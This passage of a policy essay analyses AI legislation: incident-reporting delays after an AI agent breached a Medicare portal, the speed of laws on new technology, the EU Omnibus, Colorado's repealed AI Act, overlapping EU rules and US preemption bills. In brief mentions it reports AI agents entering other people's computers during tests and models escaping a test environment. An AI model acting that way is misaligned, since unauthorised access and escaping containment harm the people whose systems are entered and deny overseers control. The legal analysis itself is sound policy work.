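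The comparison with workplace safety law is good, though it doesn't separate civil and criminal law as clearly as Santow suggests. In most of Australia, an employer that fails in a safety duty commits a criminal offence even if it was not reckless, and usually faces a fine. Prosecutors can act before an accident happens. The system works more because the duty covers how the employer runs the workplace than because of whether the penalty is called civil or criminal. The equivalent for AI would be a duty covering how a developer runs its tests, which fits more naturally in an AI statute than in a chapter of the Criminal Code on hacking.

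Criminal law would still have a use. A fine may not worry a company that expects to earn far more by releasing a model early, but the prospect of prison could worry its executives if the offence applied to individuals as well as companies. The law should reserve this offence for Santow's reckless case, in which, for example, an executive reads a report that agents are entering other people's computers and orders the test to continue.

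### The 83 days before OpenAI reported the breach

The Medicare agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days later. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days after that. Smalley and Greig report that the company waited because it wanted to give the government a full account.

A reporting deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident could have removed most of the 29 days. It would not have shortened the 54 days when OpenAI did not know of the breach. Only a duty to monitor agents could have done that, and neither an ordinary hacking offence nor a better reporting form would create such a duty. There were also delays within the government. OpenAI's email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's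 AI Safety Institute heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived. A statute that requires rapid notification should also specify who must be notified, and that recipient should have staff on duty at all hours.

A failure-to-prevent offence could make the 54 days longer. OpenAI found the Medicare breach, and Anthropic found its three intrusions, by searching old records after the Hugging Face incident. If every discovery could lead to a prosecution, a company's lawyers might advise it not to search very hard. British prosecutors reduce this problem in bribery cases by offering a *deferred prosecution agreement* to some companies that report themselves. The agreement suspends the charges if the company pays a penalty and reforms.

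An AI law could deal with the problem more directly by making a failure to search for intrusions a breach in itself. When a court decides whether a developer took reasonable steps, the law could count a prompt search and report in the developer's favour. It could also stop prosecutors from using a compulsory incident report as evidence against the company that filed it, while still letting them use evidence they found themselves. Without some protection like this, the criminal offence would discourage the disclosures the regulator needs.

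## Keeping the law current

Australia hopes to legislate in early 2027, after a breach in June 2026. That would be quick compared with earlier laws on new technology, though how quick depends on when you start counting.

### How long five laws took

The table shows the number of months from the first widely reported harm of each kind until the law came into force. The last column shows the time from signature (royal assent in Britain) until anyone had to comply.

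| Law | First prominent harm | In force | Months between them | Months from enactment to binding duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK Computer Misuse Act | Prestel hacking, from October 1984 | August 1990 | 70 | 2 |
| EU rules on models | No single harm; ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | August 2024 | 20 | 14, and 26 before the Commission could fine anyone |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Fake celebrity pornography, December 2017 | May 2025 | 89 | 0 for people who publish images, 12 for platforms |
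| EU nudification ban | Fake celebrity pornography, December 2017 | July 2026 | 103 | 5 |
| Australia's planned standards | Medicare breach, June 2026 | Not yet | 5 so far | Unknown |

Legislators passed both laws on sexual images quickly once a scandal had caught their attention, although these two laws look the slowest. In October 2023 a classmate made fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas. Her case helped persuade Senator Ted Cruz to introduce the TAKE IT DOWN bill, which became law 19 months after the pictures appeared. The EU's ban came into force seven months after the Grok pictures. The Computer Misuse Act took 28 months, counting from the Lords' ruling instead of the hacking.

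Supporters of amendments can therefore quote the short figures, which measure how fast a legislature works when it wants to act, while critics can quote the long ones, which measure how long people went without protection.

Even the short figures are misleading, because the harm comes before the amendment that responds to it. Grok produced millions of sexualised images in under two weeks, so even a law changed within a month would have come too late for the women pictured. Quick amendments work better against a harm that builds up over years, such as voice fraud, than against one that a single model update can spread to millions of users.

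A general duty takes longer to write but may already apply when a new harm appears. The EU took 32 months from ChatGPT's release to its first binding duties on models. Those duties were in force when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in May 2026, though it is disputed whether the duties covered that test. But the AI Act did not clearly address nudification, so the EU responded to that harm as slowly as a legislature with no AI statute. A fairer comparison would count how many new harms each kind of law already covered when they appeared, but five laws are far too few to make that comparison.

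The nudification ban was also quick because legislators could add it to the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025, about a month before the Grok scandal. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers separated the Omnibus's AI provisions from a larger package and fast-tracked them to postpone other duties before an August 2026 deadline.

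### Updating a statute without passing another

A legislature can let a regulator or another body make some changes to the law. The EU's compute threshold of 10^25 training operations illustrates the uses and limits of each method.

| Method | What it could do about the threshold | Who decides | How long it takes | What check remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegated act | Replace 10^25 with another figure | The Commission | Normally at least four months, plus drafting | Parliament or the member states' governments can block it |
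| Code of practice | Change what developers above the line are expected to do | Developers and experts draft it, and the Commission and a board of national representatives assess it | Just over nine months for the first code | A developer can refuse to sign and comply in another way |
| Regulator's guidance | Explain which computation counts | The Commission | About three months in 2025 | A court can reject the interpretation |
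| Review clause | Make the Commission ask whether the threshold still works | The Commission reports, and legislators decide | Years, since the 2024 text set the first full review for August 2029 | Any change needs a new law |
| Expiry date | End the Commission's power to change the figure | Parliament or the governments | The power lasts five years from August 2024 | It renews automatically unless one of them objects |

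A *delegated act* is a measure the Commission uses to change or add to parts of an EU law, under a power the legislators gave it. To change the threshold, the Commission would consult experts from the member states and normally publish a draft for four weeks of public comment. After it adopted the act, Parliament and the governments would have three months to object, and either could extend this by another three. Parliament can block a delegated act only with a majority of all its members (361 of 720), so being absent has the same effect as voting against blocking it.

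Changing the threshold could greatly alter which models face the law's strictest duties. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, the law would no longer presume that a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens posed systemic risk. Lowering it to 10^24 would impose those duties on the developer of a 30-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, without any elected body voting in favour.

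EU law limits delegated acts to "non-essential elements", so the Commission could not use one to make developers apply for a licence. Delegated acts work best when legislators chose the right thing to measure but the wrong number. Changing the number would not solve the problem of distilled models. The Commission can also add other indicators by delegated act, but somebody has to work out which ones predict danger.

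Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change the threshold of 10^26 operations. Legislators must therefore vote publicly on each change, which probably takes longer than letting the department decide.

Codes of practice can cover more detail. As Uuk points out, the EU's code lets the AI Office update what it expects of developers without reopening the Act. Formal technical standards have been much slower. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updates, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 for standards on high-risk systems. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026, 41 months after the request. By then the Commission had not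 even requested standards for general-purpose models. This matters to developers because meeting a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, while following the code does not.

Guidance is usually the quickest way to keep a law current, but it is also the one companies can rely on least. In October 2026 Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that his office would at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations" of the state's new AI law. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that such a statement does not bind future decisions or define those words. The Chamber is a business lobby and wants another twelve months before the rules apply, but this objection is right. Weiser's last term ends in January 2027, the month the law takes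 effect, so enforcement will soon pass to his successor.

A *review clause* requires someone to review the law but not to change it. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs amending. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, mentions that clause in its reasons for the nudification ban. But nudification apps had existed for five years when the AI Act passed, and the Commission did not include a ban in its November 2025 proposal, so Parliament and the governments added one after the Grok scandal.

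An expiry date pressures legislators to act because the rule lapses if they do nothing. In 2001 Congress attached expiry dates to several surveillance powers, including one that the National Security Agency later used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That power lapsed in June 2015, and Congress renewed it the next day in a narrower form that ended the bulk collection. In 2020 the House and Senate could not agree on another renewal, and the power lapsed again.

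Expiry dates therefore suit powers and temporary leniency better than protections. Colorado has used one sensibly. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), until January 2030 the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before taking action. Enforcement gets stricter if the legislature forgets to renew that clause, whereas forgetting to renew a ban on nudification tools could let their makers go back into business.

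### The EU's postponed duties

Under the original AI Act, duties for high-risk uses such as ranking job applicants would have begun on 2 August 2026, and duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices would have begun a year later. The Omnibus delayed the first set by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun.

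The legislators gave two main reasons. The standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervising those companies. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have started the duties once standards were available, or on set final dates at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Linking the duties to standards spares companies from having to comply before they are told how, but it also means that delays in writing the standards can postpone the law.

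The delay will also have effects after 2027. Under the Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. An employment agency that starts selling a ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Under the old date, the same tool would have had to comply from its first day on sale.

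The Omnibus left the main duties on general-purpose models alone. It loosened other parts of the Act by weakening a duty to ensure that staff understand AI and by narrowing the definition of a safety component, so fewer products fall under the high-risk rules. But it also gave the AI Office power over more AI systems, including those built into the largest online platforms.

### Colorado's repealed AI Act

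Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, was the broadest AI law in any American state. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that influence important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. The Act was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026, according to *AI Regulation in Flux*, by the law firm Constangy. Governor Jared Polis called a special session in August 2025, and legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026. StateScoop reports that they wanted time to revise the law after technology companies complained about its cost and its effect on innovation.

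In the spring of 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, and the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. The department argued that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Act required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The state's attorney general, who would have enforced the Act, joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that a magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

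Legislators replaced the law before the court had to make that ruling. The original had still not taken effect after two years. They introduced the replacement on 1 May 2026, the Senate gave it final approval by 34 votes to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

According to the law firm Davis Polk, the main duties that disappeared were risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care. Suppose a landlord rejects a tenant because his screening software has confused her with somebody who was evicted. Under the 2024 Act, the companies responsible would have had to look for discrimination in advance. The new law mainly applies after the decision. The landlord must tell her within 30 days what part the software played, and she can correct the false record and ask for a person to reconsider.

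The replacement also divides fault between developers and deployers in lawsuits under existing discrimination law. According to *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, a developer is not liable if a deployer uses the technology in a way the developer did not intend, advertise or agree to by contract. This could protect the developer of a general-purpose model when a landlord uses its chatbot to screen tenants, but perhaps not if the developer had advertised the model for that purpose.

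As of early December 2026, neither version of Colorado's law has applied to anyone. Colorado repealed the 2024 Act before it took effect, and the replacement is due to start on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) repeated that date on 20 November. The attorney general must adopt rules by the same day. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, his office filed a draft in August, and the Chamber was still commenting on a revised draft in late October. Davis Polk treats the start date as conditional on finishing the rules, but the General Assembly's summary includes no such condition.

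### Whether broad statutes are fragile or correctable

These events may show that broad statutes are fragile, because they create duties for thousands of companies before anyone knows how to comply, and those companies then have time to lobby against them. Constangy describes both changes as part of a shift towards lighter regulation. The events may instead show that legislators found problems and fixed them. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes Colorado's change this way because the new law focuses on the outcomes AI produces instead of the technology.

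Some critics, such as Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, accept neither reading. Raposo thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus delayed the problem without fixing it. If she is right, the same arguments will return in 2027.

The EU's record is better evidence than Colorado's that legislators can correct an AI law after passing it. The EU kept its high-risk duties and strengthened the Act in other places, whereas Colorado removed the duties at the centre of its law. But legislators in both places changed duties that had not yet taken effect, so they could not learn from companies' experience of complying. They responded to missing standards, predicted costs and political pressure, and the public record does not show how much each contributed.

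The EU's rules for general-purpose models did take effect on schedule in August 2025, even though the code of practice came out only 23 days earlier. One explanation is that the Commission could itself organise the drafting of the code, while the high-risk rules depended on outside standards bodies and 27 governments. Another is that the model rules affected a small number of developers, while the high-risk rules would have affected employers, banks and hospitals across Europe.

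Delays also affect narrower laws. New York City's law on automated hiring tools has been in force since July 2023, but Constangy dates the first fines to 2026, after an audit had found gaps in enforcement. In Britain, it took almost eight months for a minister to sign the offence of creating intimate images into force. To show that broad laws are more likely to be delayed or weakened, a researcher would have to compare broad and narrow AI laws passed at about the same time and count how many of each took effect on their original start date with their main duties intact.

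The next two years should provide better evidence about the EU. If the standards are ready in 2027 and legislators still postpone the high-risk duties, missing standards were probably not the main reason for the first delay. If the duties start on time and regulators enforce them, the Omnibus will look more like a correction. In Colorado, the most informative test would be a case where software discriminated against many people who all received proper notice but never appealed. Legislators whose aim was to refine the law would then consider restoring some duty to look for discrimination in advance.

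## Settling overlaps between AI statutes and older laws

The duties that the EU postponed to August 2028 apply to AI in products such as medical devices, which had their own safety laws long before the AI Act. Any AI statute that applies in every field will overlap with older laws. The legislature can decide how the statute and those laws fit together, or leave that to the courts.

### Four clauses and what they do

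Legislators have four main ways to order two laws that cover the same conduct. Each needs different wording.

| Result | A clause that produces it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both laws apply | "This Act does not limit any duty under the Data Protection Act." | The EU's AI Act and the GDPR, its data protection law |
| The special law prevails | "If the Medical Devices Act has a specific rule on a matter, that rule applies instead of this Act." | EU banks follow financial cybersecurity rules instead of the general ones |
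| Compliance with one law counts for the other | "An AI system that meets Part 2 of the Cyber Security Act also meets section 15 of this Act." | The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement |
| One law displaces the other | "No state may adopt or enforce a law on the matters in this Part." | The preemption clauses now before Congress |

If a statute has no such clause, courts fall back on general maxims. A specific law normally prevails over a general one, and a later law over an earlier one. These maxims are little help with AI. An AI statute is more specific about the technology, but a medical device law is more specific about the product, so each side in a lawsuit could claim that the law it relies on is the specific one. The maxims also apply only when two laws conflict, and most overlapping duties do not conflict, because a company can obey both by doing similar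 work twice.

Letting both laws apply is the safest choice for the public and the most expensive for companies. Giving priority to the more specific law saves money but leaves a gap if that law covers the subject but not the new danger. For example, a rule on testing medical software before sale may not address a model whose answers change when its developer updates it. The EU's general cybersecurity directive deals with this by letting sectoral rules take priority only if they are at least equivalent in effect.

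### A hospital assistant that fails twice

Suppose a large public hospital in the EU gives patients an AI assistant that answers questions about their treatment. A small supplier built it on another company's frontier model and sells it as a medical device. One morning the assistant shows a patient the records of 300 other people. That afternoon it tells a man to double his dose of a blood thinner, and he ends up in intensive care.

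| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline after learning of the incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | The hospital | The data protection authority | 72 hours |
| NIS2, the general cybersecurity directive | The hospital | The national cybersecurity team or authority | A warning in 24 hours, a fuller report in 72 hours, and a final report a month after that |
| Medical Devices Regulation | The supplier | The medical device authority | 10 days for unexpected serious harm, then a final report after investigating |
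| AI Act, Article 73 (for medical devices, from August 2028) | The supplier | The national authority for AI incidents | 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 55 | The model's developer | The AI Office | 15 days under the code of practice |

From August 2028, the events of this day would require at least eight reports to five authorities, with four different deadlines for the first report. Until then, they require seven reports to four authorities. The hospital must also tell the 300 patients without undue delay, since a leak of health records probably puts them at high risk. A country could reduce the number of authorities by making its medical device regulator responsible for AI incidents too.

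The supplier could have faced more reporting duties. The Cyber Resilience Act has its own, but it exempts medical devices. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, suppliers of medical devices must report only breaches of fundamental rights, such as the leak, so the supplier doesn't have to report the overdose twice.

The count could also have been much lower if the hospital had simply let patients use a general-purpose chatbot whose developer disclaims medical use. Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on the purpose its maker gives it, so the developer could argue that the medical device rules did not apply. If that argument succeeded, the AI Act's rules for high-risk devices would not apply either. The developer might then have to report only to the AI Office, while a supplier that was honest about its product's medical purpose would face every layer of regulation, even though both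 products gave the same advice. A legislature could reduce this gap by considering how people foreseeably use a product as well as what its maker says it is for.

### Which duplicates are worth keeping

Several of the hospital's reports serve different purposes. The cybersecurity team can help stop the leak on the first day, but it has no expertise in blood thinners. The medical device authority can withdraw the assistant from every hospital that uses it. Only the AI Office is well placed to ask whether the same model is giving dangerous advice through other companies' products, so the report to that office is the one older laws could least easily replace. It is also the report most likely never to be made, because the developer cannot report an incident it has not heard about, and none of these laws clearly requires the hospital or the supplier to tell the developer.

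The supplier's Article 73 report on the leak adds much less. By the time it is due, the data protection authority should have known about the leak for 12 days. The report would be valuable if the hospital had kept quiet, but otherwise it mostly adds cost.

Fines can overlap as well. If the data protection authority has fined the hospital, NIS2 sensibly bars the cybersecurity authority from fining it again for the same conduct. The AI Act only requires authorities to take earlier fines into account.

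In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, so that an organisation could file once and the system would pass the information on. The hospital would write fewer reports but still have to do most of the legal work, because each law would keep its own test of how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

### Two studies of overlapping EU law

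The European Parliament's industry committee commissioned a study of these overlaps, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) compared the AI Act with eight other digital laws and with the EU's general framework for product safety. They concluded that each law is well targeted by itself but that the laws together create "significant regulatory complexity".

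One of their main examples is the assessment an organisation must do before using a system. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment for risky uses of personal data. The AI Act requires some deployers, including public bodies, to assess the effect of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights. If the hospital used AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first, it would need both. Graux and colleagues found that the two assessments differ in scope, procedure and supervision. The AI Act lets a deployer build on its data protection assessment, but the deployer must still cover what that assessment left out.

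Graux and colleagues also found that counting compliance with one law towards another does not always remove doubt. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can be presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but the two laws only partly match. They recommend joint guidance from regulators and mutual recognition of assessments in the short term, and want the EU to consider consolidating its digital laws in the long term. The committee asked them to keep the competitiveness of Europe's AI industry in mind, which may explain why they discuss the burdens of duplication more than its benefits.

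Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) consulted people who have to deal with the overlaps for *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. They chose a mixture of civil society groups and companies, including banks, manufacturers and health care businesses. Two researchers sorted the transcripts into themes.

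Most participants supported the AI Act's aims. Companies complained that they had to write similar documents for different laws, that definitions conflicted, and that authorities did not coordinate. More worrying themes included avoidance of high-risk products and "calculated non-compliance". Civil society groups warned that simplification could become an excuse to weaken people's rights.

The interviews are good evidence of what the problems are, but not of how common they are. The sample was small, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. The high-risk duties had also not yet taken effect, so companies were describing their preparations and fears rather than experience of being regulated.

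### The EU's fight over product laws

Hacker and colleagues also recommended moving more of the AI Act's product rules into sectoral law. This became one of the hardest disputes in the Digital Omnibus negotiations.

The original Act listed product laws in two sections of its first annex. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly for the 12 laws in Section A, including those on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. A company that makes a surgical robot must meet both the Act and the Medical Devices Regulation, but can combine the paperwork. For the laws in Section B, including those on cars and aircraft, the AI requirements apply to companies only when the EU writes them into the sectoral rules.

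In March 2026 Parliament wanted to integrate AI duties into existing product regimes (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Sectoral interplay set to be key sticking point in AI law revision*). Germany, which has a large machinery industry, pushed for sectoral rules to take precedence over the AI Act. The following month Parliament's negotiators rejected a compromise. Centre-right members had pushed for integration (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU lawmakers, countries butt heads on AI Act's sectoral interplay*). Some governments feared that integration would weaken protection and split the rules between sectors, and preferred targeted fixes and clearer guidance.

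The deal legislators announced in May gave the Act's critics what they wanted only for machinery. The Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for AI under the Machinery Regulation. Medical devices and the other products stayed under the Act, but the Commission gained the power to limit the Act's requirements where a sectoral law already has similar ones. The argument about medical devices is not over, because the Commission separately proposed in December 2025 to move them to Section B as part of a reform of medical device law.

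For a factory robot, the deal is probably an improvement. Machinery inspectors understand crushing injuries better than an AI regulator does, and a manufacturer can work from one set of requirements. But the Commission may write the new requirements late or make them weaker. Sectoral rules are also slower to deal with a danger that appears in many products at once. If a popular general-purpose model ignored emergency stop commands, the EU might have to change the rules for machinery, cars and aircraft separately. The Act's duties on the model's developer would still apply, which is a good reason to keep them in a horizontal statute even if the product rules move elsewhere.

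### Preemption in the United States

In the United States the main overlap is between state and federal law. Federal law prevails when the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. A president cannot displace state law alone. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, as it later did in Colorado. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since that month. EPIC is right about presidents, but its claim is too broad for agencies, whose rules can displace state law if Congress has given them that power.

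Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Some federal proposals would preserve stronger state laws, but several of the most prominent bills and drafts of 2026 would not.

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The draft would leave in place laws that apply to everyone, the right to sue under common law, and rules on how people deploy, distribute or use AI, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

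The line between development and use is hard to draw for a general-purpose model. Arkansas's law on sexual deepfakes depends on whether a tool had "reasonable safeguards". A developer could argue that the law regulates development because those safeguards are built during training. Arkansas could reply that the law regulates what the company offers to the public. California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data is a clearer case, and Trahan's office said the draft would displace it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, thought the draft had the best federal safety framework so far but would do more harm than good because it displaced too much state law.

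Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. It drops the three-year limit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, but California could argue that the bill doesn't block its existing duties because they are not "new."

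The FRONTIER Act would sometimes replace a state rule with a stronger federal one. It counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident, whereas California requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or injury. But the Act would also bar state reporting rules for incidents it does not cover itself. A state could not, for example, make developers report lesser safety failures such as dangerous medical advice. Oddly, a state also could not require a developer to publish its safety tests, but it apparently could make it a crime to release a model without taking reasonable steps to make it safe, because that is not a rule about disclosure, audits or reporting.

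The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Under the bill, officials who gave catastrophic risk as their reason for such a suspension would have to follow the new procedure.

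### Anthropic's draft and the Democrats' plans

In October, Politico published Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need a court's approval before blocking a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let it block the model first and defend its decision afterwards.

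The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same casualty and damage figures, so the critics concentrated on procedure. They pointed out that Anthropic's draft would make it harder to block models and would let evaluators register without a licence. Bullock warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, and Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Bullock also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so much of the dispute is about whether its draft is strong enough to justify displacing state laws. The company has promised to rewrite the preemption clause, which it said was "not precise enough".

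Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles on 7 October. It includes mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). The same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Cato Institute's Londoño (2026) replied to Cantwell in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework* that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it displaced the patchwork of state laws.

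| Proposal | State AI laws it would displace | State criminal, election and consumer law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Laws aimed at developing models, for three years | Stays if it is general or regulates use |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Stays, and the bill expressly protects criminal and consumer laws on using AI |
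| Anthropic's draft (October) | Some laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Probably stays, since the draft targets other subjects, but the clause is being rewritten |
| Cantwell's framework (October) | None, because it is a set of principles and not a bill | Stays |
| House liability draft (October) | None, unless it makes the federal right to sue the only one | Criminal and election law stay, and consumer claims probably do too |

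All five proposals would therefore leave in place a state ban on sharing fake videos of candidates, although the ban would still have to comply with the First Amendment. States could also still bring ordinary fraud charges against someone who clones a voice. They would mainly lose power over developers, and under the FRONTIER Act that loss would be permanent in the areas where they have done the most to regulate frontier models.

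Displacing state laws would be reasonable if federal regulators enforced strong rules and updated them. A safer design would make the federal rules a minimum and let states go further, as many American environmental and consumer laws do. Developers would then have to follow several sets of rules, but only a few companies train frontier models, and they can afford to comply. If Congress insists on a single national rule, it could at least let the displacement expire after a few years, as the June draft would have done.

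As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
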